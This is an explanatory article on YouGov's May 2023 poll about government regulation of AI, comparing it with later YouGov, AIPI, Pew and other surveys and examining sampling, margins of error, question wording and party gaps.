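# YouGov's 2023 US poll on government regulation of artificial intelligence

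## Whether AI should be regulated at all: the May 2023 question and its answers

The Economist/YouGov poll is a weekly online survey of about 1,500 US adult citizens that YouGov runs for *The Economist*. On 20–23 May 2023, YouGov asked how much the government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). About 72% of respondents wanted AI regulated heavily or somewhat, 8% wanted no regulation, and the rest were not sure. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured regulation.

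At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, reports that by late January 2023, 60% of Americans told Monmouth University they had heard of ChatGPT or something like it. In mid-March, only 18% of the 10,701 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023) had heard "a lot" about it. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate and asked for new regulation of his industry. YouGov began interviewing four days later, and the article presenting the results on its US website (YouGov, 2023) opened with Altman's testimony.

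"Americans want AI regulated" can mean at least four things: that they want some rules, that they want more rules than there are now, that they want a particular regulator to write the rules, or that they trust that regulator to do it well. The May question is about the first. YouGov's article does not cover trust.

### The question and the topline

YouGov's article paraphrases the question without quoting it. The fullest account of the answer options comes from Science & Enterprise (2023), a news site on science and business, which gives them as "heavily regulated by government, somewhat regulated, or not regulated at all". Among all respondents, 35% chose heavily regulated, 37% somewhat regulated and 8% not regulated at all, while 21% said they were not sure.

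Those four figures add up to 101%, and YouGov's own article gives the unsure share as 20%, not 21%. Rounding probably explains both. True shares of 34.6, 36.8, 8.0 and 20.6% would add up to exactly 100% and still round to 35, 37, 8 and 21, and a share very close to 20.5% can appear as 20 in one table and 21 in another. Many columns in the tables that The Economist/YouGov (2023) published for the previous week's poll, 13–16 May, also total 99% or 101%. Because of rounding, the true combined share for "heavily" and "somewhat" could be anywhere between 71% and 73%, so YouGov's "nearly three-quarters" is slightly high but fair.

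Even if every undecided respondent had opposed regulation, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

Altman did not create this support either, since 71% of respondents to a 2017 Morning Consult poll already agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14% disagreed, according to AI Impacts. It is harder to tell from polls of the public whether ChatGPT raised support, because pollsters kept changing the question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) provides better evidence of change because it compares two survey waves with identical wording. The share of local officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, while most of their other opinions about AI hardly changed. Local officials are not the public, but the increase suggests that opinion on regulation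 was changing when YouGov ran its poll, at least among people in politics.

### How 1,500 people stand in for a country

YouGov took its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, so the panel is not a random sample of the country. Pew instead uses a probability panel, whose members it recruits at random. YouGov tries to make up for the difference in two stages.

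The first is sample matching. YouGov drew a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau, and made sure the sample had the right mix of gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. For each person in the sample, YouGov looked for a panel member who resembled them and interviewed the panel member instead.

Matching is never perfect, so YouGov then weights the sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If too few young men without a degree took part, each of those who did counts for more. For this poll YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, turnout and vote in the 2020 election, voter registration and party. For party, it used each person's last answer before June 2022 and weighted to its estimate of the split at that time, 34% Democratic and 31% Republican. A respondent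 who switched parties in the spring of 2023 is therefore weighted under their old party, which keeps the weighting from erasing a real shift in party loyalties.

What remains is the luck of the draw, and the margin of error describes its usual size. For a share p among n people, the margin at the customary 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,500 people and a share of 50%, where the margin of error is widest, the margin before weighting is 2.5 points. Weighting widens it, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than its size suggests. A standard approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of their spread around their average of one. In the poll of 13–16 May, the weights ran from 0.125 to 5.534, so the largest was 44 times the smallest. But most were close to one, and s was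 only 0.46. This gives a multiplier of 1.10 and a margin of 2.8 points, the same figure YouGov published for that week.

The margin of error can differ considerably between polls of the same size. The Economist/YouGov (2023) reported 3.4 points for 29 April–2 May, again with 1,500 respondents, which implies much more uneven weights. For the poll with the AI question, YouGov reported "approximately 3%", or a multiplier of about 1.19.

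These calculations assume that, after matching and weighting, the sample behaves like a random one. The formula cannot test this assumption. Matching and weighting correct for the traits on YouGov's list, which does not include whether people regularly use AI.

### Is the party gap real?

Among Democrats 79% wanted AI heavily or somewhat regulated, and among Republicans 73%. To see whether six points are more than chance, one needs the number of people in each group. YouGov's article does not give it, but the previous week's poll is a close stand-in, with the same method and total size: 531 Democrats and 398 Republicans. The margin on the difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both:

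1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21/531 + 0.73 × 0.27/398) = 5.6 points

Before weighting, a six-point gap just exceeds the margin of error. The multiplier of 1.19 raises the margin to about 6.6 points, which is larger than the gap. Even with the previous week's milder weights, the margin would be 6.1. If the parties did not differ, a gap this large would still appear in roughly one poll in thirteen. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since the unrounded gap could be as small as five points or as large as seven. Democrats were probably somewhat keener on regulation, but this poll alone cannot establish that.

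The Republican majority is much more certain. The margin of error on the 73% is about five points after weighting, so the lower end is about 68%, far above half. The crosstabs (tables that break a result down by group) therefore confirm Science & Enterprise's report of bipartisan support.

Party figures that combine "heavily" and "somewhat" may still hide a disagreement about degree, since one party could mostly want heavy regulation and the other only some. The published accounts do not split the two answers by party. A similar question from an April 2023 Ipsos poll, about the role government should have in overseeing AI, suggests that the difference matters. *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*, an overview of such polls, reports that 45% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans chose a major role, while 48% and 53% chose a minor one. The parties are nine points apart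 when the two answers are combined, but 14 points apart on a major role alone.

Other evidence on party differences is mixed. Among local officials surveyed in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed with government regulation, a far wider gap than YouGov found in the public, though the Republican figure had risen from 43% a year earlier. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including the United States, finds that political ideology does not shape support for AI regulation. That result covers the seven countries together, so a modest party gap could still exist in the United States.

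Independents were less likely than members of either party to favour regulation because 29% of them were not sure. The published accounts do not give their level of support, but if the sample had the same party make-up as the week before (34% Democrats, 36% independents, 31% Republicans), about 64% of independents must have favoured regulation for the total to reach 72%. That leaves roughly 7% against, about the same as in the whole sample. By this estimate, independents who had an opinion favoured regulation by about nine to one, as other respondents did.

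Independents' uncertainty also seems to reflect a general habit more than a view about AI. In the poll of 13–16 May, 42% of independents could not say whether Venezuela was a friend or an enemy of the United States, compared with 28% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. On who was winning the war in Ukraine, 24% of independents were unsure, compared with 16% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans. Independents also follow politics less, with 15% saying they did so "hardly at all", two to three times the share in either party.

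### Age and the use of AI

Age divided respondents more sharply than party did. Among those aged 18 to 29, 27% wanted heavy regulation and 12% wanted none, compared with 41% and 5% of those 65 and over. If the groups were the same size as the previous week's (306 and 348 people), the 14-point difference in support for heavy regulation has a margin of error of about 8.5 points after weighting, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the youngest group was more than twice as likely to want heavy regulation as to want none.

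Younger people also use AI more often. According to YouGov, 43% of adults under 45 used it at least somewhat often, against 8% of those aged 45 and older, and use was higher among people with more education and those who work mostly from home. "At least somewhat often" combines the top two answers on a four-step scale. When YouGov asked the question in January, in a *Daily Survey* (2023) of 1,000 citizens, 6% answered "very often" and 17% "somewhat often". That total of 23% is close to May's one in four, so use had apparently not risen much in between. People mentioned using AI for fairly ordinary tasks, such as doing homework, writing for a podcast, writing messages to clients and answering everyday questions.

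People who use AI were more likely than the sample as a whole to support regulating it, though one might expect them to resist regulation because they are young and like the product. Among users, 35% wanted heavy regulation, the same as in the whole sample, and 49% wanted some, for a total of 84% compared with 72% overall. At most 16% of users were unsure or opposed, compared with 29% overall.

This is also evidence against reading the poll as a measure of hostility to AI. When asked how text generators such as ChatGPT would affect society, 34% of all respondents said the effect would be bad and 19% said it would be good. Among those who use AI at least somewhat often, 52% said good and 11% said bad. This group had the most positive view of the technology and was also among the most supportive of regulating it.

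The figures for users also give a rough check on the opt-in panel. People who sign up for online surveys may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. Suppose the true share of users was 15% rather than 25%. If 84% of users and about 68% of everyone else wanted regulation, total support would fall from 72% to a little over 70%. An error that large in the estimate of AI use would barely change the estimate of support for regulation.

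### What "somewhat regulated" covers

YouGov's scale had two answers in favour of regulation and one against. People who know little about a subject tend to choose the middle of a scale, and here the middle answer counted as support for regulation. The same results could be reported quite differently, as 35% wanting heavy regulation and 45% wanting less or none.

Two polls from April 2023, before Altman's testimony, help show how much the result depends on the answer options. Fox News asked registered voters how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI, and offered two degrees of importance and two of unimportance. Ipsos offered a major role, a minor role or no role. The figures for both polls come from AI Impacts.

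| Poll in 2023 | Strongest answer | Answers in between | Flat rejection | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | 35% heavily | 37% somewhat | 8% not at all | 21% |
| Fox News, April | 35% very important | 41% somewhat, 13% not very | 8% not at all | about 3% |
| Ipsos, April | 38% major role | 49% minor role | 13% no role | none recorded |

In each poll, a little over a third chose the strongest answer and about a tenth rejected regulation outright. The share choosing the middle answers varied more, and it was larger in the two polls where hardly anyone ended up without an opinion. It seems that many of the people who told YouGov they were not sure would have said "somewhat" or "minor" if pressed. The comparison is rough, since the questions and samples differ. But 76% favored regulation even on Fox News's balanced scale, so YouGov's lopsided scale cannot be the only reason it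 found a majority.

It is harder to say what people who chose "somewhat regulated" had in mind. They could have meant a rule that companies must label machine-written text, or much more than that. Ipsos also asked about specific measures, and 74% supported requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications, which is a fairly strict form of regulation. Only 38% had wanted a major government role, and 13% had wanted none. Even if everyone in both groups supported licensing, at least 23% of the sample must have chosen a minor role and supported licensing too. That is nearly half of those who chose a minor role, assuming that the same people answered both questions. Many respondents evidently thought a "minor" role could include licensing, and "somewhat regulated" may have included it as well.

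YouGov's wording avoids the common fault of giving respondents a reason to agree. In 2022, a survey by the Harris Poll and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found that 82% agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", a benefit few people would turn down. YouGov's options, as Science & Enterprise reports them, contain no such reason, so its lower figure of 72% is probably the better guide to opinion.

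In May 2023 the United States had no general federal law on AI, but laws on fraud, discrimination and copyright already applied to companies that used it. A respondent who thought those laws were enough could also truthfully answer "somewhat regulated" without wanting Congress to do anything. To identify such people, a pollster has to ask whether regulation should change. YouGov had done this in February for *Regulation of Industries* (2023), which offered a choice of more regulation, less, or no change.

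## Wanting more regulation than exists now: YouGov's other questions

Someone who answered "somewhat regulated" in May because she is content with present law would pick "no change" if asked whether AI should be more or less regulated than now. She would be counted as a supporter of regulation in a headline based on the first question, but not in one based on the second.

Whether people want more regulation than exists now depends on how much they want in total and how much they think there already is. Two people who want the same rules will therefore answer differently if one of them believes that AI companies already face strict oversight. The share wanting more regulation can also change because the law changes or people learn what it is, even if nobody changes their mind about the right amount. US policy changed in these years when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed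 reporting duties on some AI developers, and again when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Few respondents probably followed these changes closely.

### From 58% to 78% in 2023

From 3 to 10 February 2023, YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adult citizens about the regulation of 44 industries. Each person saw only part of the list, and 874 people gave an answer for AI. Of these, 33% wanted it much more regulated, 25% somewhat more, 6% somewhat less and 4% much less, while 16% wanted no change and 16% were not sure. In total, 58% wanted more regulation of AI, second only to the 64% for pharmaceuticals. The margin of error on the 58% figure is about 3.6 points after weighting, wider than the 2.4 points for the whole sample because fewer people answered about AI.

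Six months later the figure had risen 20 points to 78%. The later figure comes from one of two polls of 1,000 people that YouGov ran between 14 and 27 August. The margin of error on the difference between the February and August figures is about five points, so the rise is much larger than chance would likely explain.

The August figure is also odd because it is higher than the 72% who wanted AI heavily or somewhat regulated in May. Anyone who wants more regulation presumably wants some, so if people answered consistently, the first group could not be larger than the second. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the form of the question probably matters too. In May a fifth of respondents were not sure, compared with only about a tenth when YouGov later asked about more or less regulation of AI on its own. People may find it easier to say that a new technology needs "somewhat more"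 regulation than to say how much it needs in all.

### The later surveys

YouGov has since repeated the question in both forms. It asked about AI within a list of industries in September 2024 and again in *Industry regulation* (2025), and asked the question alone in *AI Uses* (2025) and *AI* (2026). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution on AI, commissioned a separate 2023 YouGov poll, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023).

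| Dates | Form | Answers | Much more | Somewhat more | No change | Less | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 Feb 2023 | list of 44 | 874 | 33% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| Aug 2023 | AI alone | about 1,000 | 78% in total | | | | |
| 9–12 Sept 2024 | list of 40 | 1,124 | 49% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| 23–25 Apr 2025 | AI alone | 1,099 | 38% | 35% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| 25–27 Aug 2025 | list of 42 | 512 | 50% | 21% | 8% | 7% | 14% |
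| 31 Mar–2 Apr 2026 | AI alone | about 1,100 | 48% | 27% | 9% | 4% | 11% |

YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 58% wanted more regulation of "the technology industry". Despite the survey's title, that question wasn't about AI specifically, so the figure doesn't belong in the table. Treating it as a figure for AI would create a false dip in March 2024.

Each time YouGov has asked since August 2023, between 71% and 78% of respondents have wanted more regulation of AI. How strongly they want it has varied much more. The share wanting AI "much more" regulated rose from 38% in April 2025 to 48% a year later, an increase of about twice the margin of error.

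### Opinion or context?

The August 2023 poll also asked how concerned people were about 15 possible results of AI, such as deepfakes, political propaganda and the loss of privacy. At least two-thirds were somewhat or very concerned about each. If these questions came first, respondents had just considered a list of dangers when they were asked about regulation. YouGov's article describes the worries before regulation, but the questionnaire may have used a different order.

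In 2026, YouGov asked about regulation in question 7, before presenting a list of 15 worries in question 23, and 75% still wanted more regulation. The worries had hardly changed since 2023. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes was 60% in 2023 and 63% in 2026, and for privacy it was 54% both times. So a poll can get a result close to 2023's 78% without listing the dangers first. The list could still have added a few points in 2023, since a three-point difference between two polls of this size is within the margin of error.

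A second difference in context is that in February respondents judged AI in a list of industries that included restaurants and fashion, while in August they apparently judged it by itself. The cleanest way to remove this effect is to compare two polls that both used a list. Between February 2023 and September 2024, support for more regulation of AI rose from 58% to 72%, with a margin of error of about five points on the increase. YouGov (2024) reports a rise of 15 points, presumably from unrounded figures, and little change in views on most other industries. The increase is therefore unlikely to come from a general shift in favor of regulation among Americans or from a change in YouGov's panel.

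This evidence is not conclusive. Support for more regulation of professional sports fell by 11 points over the same period for no obvious reason, so large swings occur in these lists. The 71% for AI in August 2025 confirms the later level, but February's 58% comes from a single survey.

The pattern of changes also suggests a real shift in opinion. Between the two lists, the share wanting less regulation halved and "no change" fell from 16% to 8%, while "not sure" fell by only two points. The rise in support for more regulation therefore did not come mainly from undecided people forming an opinion. It was largest among younger adults, going from 48% to 67% among those under 30 and from 49% to 67% among those aged 30 to 44, compared with a rise from 66% to 73% among those aged 45 to 64. The share of people under 45 who wanted AI less regulated fell from nearly a fifth in February 2023 to about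 a tenth in September 2024.

Support for more regulation was slightly higher when YouGov asked about AI or the technology industry alone than when it included them in the list, though both differences could be due to chance. In 2025, 73% wanted more regulation of AI when asked about it alone and 71% when it was in the list, in surveys four months apart. For the technology industry, support was 58% in March 2024, when the question opened a survey, and 53% in the list that September.

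Whether the question is asked alone or in a list has a clearer effect on how strongly people answer. For technology, 38% chose "somewhat more" when the question was asked alone and 30% when it was in the list. For AI in 2025, 35% chose "somewhat more" alone and 21% in the list, while 38% chose "much more" alone and 50% in the list. Perhaps people who have just said that restaurants need no new rules want to show that they see AI differently.

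A change of opinion probably accounts for about 14 points of the 20-point change between February and August 2023. The form of the question may account for another two to five, which leaves little to be explained by the list of worries or by chance. The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes opinion had moved as far by August 2023 as it had by September 2024. YouGov found 57% support in August 2023 for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, about the same as in April and June. So if alarm about AI drove the change in opinion, most of that change had probably happened by April, within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

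Question order makes the latest rise harder to interpret too. In April 2025, YouGov asked about regulation third, after two fairly neutral questions on how AI would affect society and the respondent's own life. In 2026, people first said how they felt about AI and how far they trusted it to do four things, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all to make ethical decisions. Saying so may have made some of them readier to choose "much more regulated". But at least part of the rise is probably real, because opinion of AI also worsened on other questions. The share expecting "very negative" effects on society grew from 17% to 24%, and the share expecting fewer jobs in the United States from 53% to 64%.

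### Has the party gap moved?

The next table gives the share of each party that wants more regulation, with the share that wants "much more" in brackets. YouGov's article on the August 2023 poll does not break down its 78% figure by party.

| Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | 63% (32%) | 53% (32%) | 57% (35%) | 6 points |
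| Sept 2024 | 80% (61%) | 70% (48%) | 65% (37%) | 15 points |
| Apr 2025 | 79% (43%) | 68% (40%) | 71% (29%) | 8 points |
| Aug 2025 | 76% (55%) | 72% (52%) | 67% (44%) | 9 points |

Only the September 2024 gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about nine points. But the four gaps average between nine and ten points, with a margin of about five, so Democrats really were keener on more regulation over these years. It is doubtful whether the gap has grown. It was nine points wider in September 2024 than in February 2023, but the margin of error on that change is more than 12 points.

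The change in how strongly people feel is much clearer. In February 2023, Republicans were as likely as Democrats to want AI "much more" regulated. By September 2024, the Democratic share had nearly doubled while the Republican share had hardly changed. The resulting 24-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error. It narrowed to 14 points in April 2025 and 11 that August, but the August figure is very uncertain because only about 150 people from each party answered.

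The September 2024 survey also took place at the height of a presidential campaign. In it, 49% said Kamala Harris wanted to increase government regulation and 52% said Donald Trump wanted to decrease it. YouGov lists these questions after the one on industries, so they probably did not influence answers to that question, but the campaign itself may have led people to answer it along party lines. If so, it affected answers about AI far less than those about some other industries. On firearms, 87% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap four times as wide as the one on AI.

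### Narrower questions

Support is lower when the question concerns AI in a particular setting. On 20–28 July 2023, YouGov asked 2,000 US adult citizens whether the government should regulate how workplaces use AI (*AI and Jobs*, 2023). Half said yes, 21% said no and 29% were not sure. The question did not mention current regulation, so the answers do not show whether people wanted more than existing employment law.

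The many unsure respondents account for only part of the difference from May, when 8% rejected any regulation of AI. Among people with an opinion, about 70% favoured regulating AI at work, compared with about 90% for regulating AI in general. The workplace question was yes-or-no, without a "somewhat" option for people who were only partly convinced, and some people may think employers should decide how their companies use software. Many workers also had little experience of AI in their jobs, as 55% never used it at work.

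YouGov asked this question last, after others about job losses from AI. That order probably raised support, so 50% looks more like a high estimate than a low one. But it could also have lowered support, because 74% had just said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI.

Party mattered more here than in the February survey. Among Democrats, 62% wanted the government to regulate AI at work, compared with 48% of Republicans and 41% of independents. The 14-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about twice its margin of error. Support was also higher among people under 30 (54%) than among those 65 and over (45%), whereas in May older people had been keener on heavy regulation. The older group was no more opposed than the younger one, but 36% were unsure, perhaps because many people that age no longer work.

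Support for regulation seems to be higher when a question names the decisions at stake. In March 2024, YouGov asked whether Congress should regulate the use of algorithms in "high-stakes decision-making", giving hiring, mortgage approval and health care as examples. Sixty per cent supported this, 18% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

In the 2026 survey, YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, an ongoing dispute. Although 75% had just said that AI should be more regulated, only 40% opposed blocking the states, while 31% supported it and 30% were not sure. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because YouGov did not say whether a federal law would replace the state ones. Someone who wants strict national rules could reasonably support a block that came with them.

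## Support for a federal agency and fear of too little regulation: AIPI and Pew

YouGov asked whether there should be more or less regulation, but not who should regulate AI. AIPI commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 registered voters on 18–21 July 2023, including about one option, a federal agency. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 56% supported having a federal agency regulate the use of AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.3 points.

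The Hill paraphrases the question, and AI Impacts lists it as "a federal agency regulating the use of artificial intelligence". Neither version describes the agency as new, so a voter who thinks the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, should deal with AI could say yes as readily as one who wants a new regulator.

Support for a federal agency was 16 points lower than the 72% who had wanted AI heavily or somewhat regulated in May. The margin of error on that difference is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The pollster is also unlikely to explain it, because YouGov did the interviewing both times. AIPI's poll covered registered voters, while the May poll covered all adult citizens. But voters tend to be older than non-voters and to follow politics more closely, and in May older people were the most likely to want heavy regulation. If anything,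 polling registered voters should have raised support.

The remaining explanation is the wording of the questions. Someone could want rules for AI and still dislike the idea of a federal agency, perhaps because courts or states could enforce the rules instead. Among people with an opinion, 90% favoured regulation in May and 80% favoured an agency in July. If only 20% of AIPI's voters had been unsure, as in May, support for an agency would have been about 64%. So about half of the 16-point gap comes from greater opposition and half from greater uncertainty.

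### How firm is the majority for an agency?

Other pollsters asked about a similar agency in 2023, and some compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The figures below come from AI Impacts, except the last row, which is from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023).

| Poll in 2023 | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neither |
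|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | federal agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Public First, March | new agency like the FDA | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Data for Progress, March and September | dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | federal agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Ipsos, April | oversight body for AI | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| AIPI, July | federal agency | 56% | 14% | 30% |
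| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | federal agency | 62% | 38% | 0% |

Support never falls below half. Opposition varies more and tends to be higher where few people gave no opinion. The Vanderbilt question used almost the same words as AIPI's but offered only "support" and "oppose". Support was six points higher than in AIPI's poll, and opposition was 24 points higher. Vanderbilt sampled adults and AIPI sampled voters, but it looks as if most of AIPI's undecided voters would have said no if they had had to choose. The undecided in May might have settled for "somewhat regulated", but a yes-or-no question about an agency has no middle option.

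AIPI's ratio of four supporters to every opponent therefore depends heavily on the "not sure" option, though the majority does not. Support also seems to have been stable. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, got identical results in March and September, which fits the earlier estimate that most of the change in opinion had happened by April.

The only party result in AIPI's announcement of the poll is that Republicans backed an agency by two to one. In the Vanderbilt figures, 76% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 54% of Republicans were in favour, which weakens any claim of consensus. With about 300 people from each party, the margin of error on the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be around eight points, so the gap is real. It is much wider than the six-point gap in May. Part of the reason may be that people with no view on AI had to answer anyway and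 relied on their view of the federal government.

The partisan gap was smaller in 2026, when AIPI asked about a review process rather than an agency. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release.

### Questions that come after arguments

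AIPI's July 2023 poll also asked how far the federal government should regulate AI. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reports that 58% wanted thorough regulation and 15% wanted no government involvement. A plurality of Republicans wanted thorough regulation. AI Impacts notes that respondents read brief arguments before answering this question, but does not say the same about the agency question.

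The 58% is well above the 35% who chose "heavily regulated" in May, but the published results show no middle answer. Compared with May, the strongest answer gained 23 points, while outright rejection and "undecided" gained seven each. Those gains total 37 points, the same as the share who said "somewhat" in May. The lack of a middle answer could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the arguments persuaded no one. "Thorough" also sounds more favorable than "heavy".

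The same poll offers a rough check on the arguments' effect. Without them, 72% of respondents wanted to slow the development of AI and 12% wanted to speed it up. After brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The arguments may explain some of the ten-point rise, but the second wording is also easier to agree with. AIPI's announcement reported 72% against 8%. If AI Impacts has transcribed the results correctly, the announcement combined the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second.

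A question of this kind measures opinion after a very short debate. There is a good case for asking it when the subject is unfamiliar. AIPI also found 56% support for regulating the supply chain of specialised chips, which few voters can have thought about before, and without the arguments most people would have been guessing. The result is a reasonable forecast of opinion after a public debate, if that debate uses the same arguments and gives both sides a fair hearing, but it is a much weaker estimate of what people think now.

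The obvious objection is that the sponsor, AIPI, chose the arguments. AIPI has never hidden its position. Its first announcement said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill that role. AIPI described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, which gives it a stake in what its polls find.

Some of AIPI's questions lean toward its own views. In a later survey of 1,053 people, AIPI asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or on "unknown but more dangerous threats". The second answer, which matches AIPI's concern with catastrophic risks, won by 53% to 19%. An opponent could have described the same choice as real harms versus speculative ones, and would probably have got a different result. Other questions in that survey are more balanced, giving a few sentences each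 to supporters' arguments and detractors' replies.

### The California bill

A 2024 dispute suggests how much a sponsor's wording can affect poll results. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models in California to take safety precautions, and would have let the state sue them for violations. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports a poll of 1,005 likely voters on 9–12 August, which the California Chamber of Commerce publicised. Respondents read that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for failing to follow orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state, but they read no argument in favour of the bill. Of those polled, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

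The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported that AIPI found 65% support for the same bill in the same state that month, 37 points more than the Chamber's poll found. The magazine calls AIPI "a pro-regulation polling shop", but it also quotes a Democratic strategist, unconnected with the bill, who judged AIPI's question much fairer than the Chamber's. The Chamber's question was also factually misleading, because the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model.

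A gap of that size is less unusual than it sounds. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, found that 76% supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty", which would mean much the same thing.

AIPI responded to its critics by writing its next questionnaire with one of them, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. The poll surveyed 1,018 likely California voters in September 2024. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it after reading a summary of the arguments for and against it. AIPI's three earlier polls had found between 59% and 70% support, so its own wording had evidently not created the majority.

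Even so, the lead shrank as voters heard more. It fell from 37 points on the first question to 26 when they chose between fuller sets of arguments, and to 15 when they also learned which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side. Ball's version of the opposing case was mainly about open-source AI and the concentration of power, not the jobs and investment that the Chamber had stressed. It is unknown how the bill would have done against the Chamber's argument in an otherwise balanced question.

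The California episode doesn't show how many points, if any, to take off AIPI's 2023 figures, but one comparison is reassuring. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's...*, a later AIPI poll of 1,132 registered voters on a different survey platform, found that 75% thought the government should do more to regulate AI. That is close to the 78% in favor of more regulation that YouGov, which had no stake in the answer, found in August 2023 without AIPI's involvement.

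### Pew: too far, or not far enough?

Pew interviewed people on 17–23 July 2023, the same week as AIPI. It asked, "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread, which is your greater concern?" The Pew Research Center (2023) topline shows that 67% chose "Government will not go far enough regulating their use", 31% chose the concern that government would go too far, and 2% gave no answer.

Pew put this question only to the 3,813 of its 5,057 respondents who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. They represented about three-quarters of US adults, so the share of all adults who feared too little regulation could be anywhere from about 50% to about 75%, depending on the views of those who weren't asked. Secondhand accounts tend to omit this detail. Governing (2023), a magazine about state and local government, reported the 67% as a share of survey respondents and described the subject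 as generative AI rather than chatbots. Pew also corrected one of its own charts, which had described the people asked as employed adults.

This is a forced choice, with no option for people who thought the government would get it about right, had no opinion or worried about both errors. Weak and strong preferences count equally. Other forced-choice questions from 2023 had majorities on the same side. Ipsos found in April that 75% saw the unchecked development of AI as a bigger risk than regulation slowing it down, and in July a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of registered voters found 79% for more regulation and 21% for less.

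Pew's version also mixes how much regulation people want with how much they expect. Someone who wants only light regulation may still worry that government will not go far enough if she expects Congress to do nothing, so the 67% doesn't measure how many people want strict regulation. It may also leave out people who want strict rules but expect government to go too far.

Pew's sample, however, is the best of the three. According to the Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023), Pew draws residential addresses at random, so nearly every adult has some chance of an invitation. People can still refuse, so Pew weights its results too. The margin of error for those who answered this question is about two points.

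In Pew's survey, 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans feared too little regulation. If the parties were about as large among those asked this question as in the full sample, the margin of error on this 16-point gap is about four points. That makes the gap far more certain than the six-point one in YouGov's May poll. However, Pew's party groups differ from YouGov's because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. These leaners made up about two-fifths of each group in Pew's survey.

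### The same worry in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, and 19% were content with the pace, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). These are opinions about the technology, and some of the 63% may not think regulation would help.

A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to Pew's 67% in February and March 2026, when 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Annenberg's respondents were judging what the government had done, while Pew's were predicting what it would do, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

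In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little", a gap of 24 points. Some Democrats may have been expressing a view of the administration, since any question about what "the government" has done or will do is partly about who runs it. Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026. By March 2025, Republicans already had more trust than Democrats in the country's ability to regulate AI, according to another Pew survey cited in The Next Web (2026).

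### Which figures can be compared

| | YouGov | AIPI, agency | AIPI, level | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2023 | 20–23 May | 18–21 July | 18–21 July | 17–23 July |
| Population | 1,500 adult citizens | 1,001 registered voters | 1,001 registered voters | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT |
| Sampling | opt-in panel | online, by YouGov | online, by YouGov | probability panel |
| Question | how much government should regulate AI | whether a federal agency should regulate the use of AI | thorough regulation or none, after brief arguments | greater concern about regulation of chatbots |
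| Options | heavily, somewhat, not at all, not sure | support, oppose, not sure | thorough or none; 27% chose neither | too far, not far enough |
| Main result | 72% heavily or somewhat | 56% support | 58% thorough | 67% not far enough |
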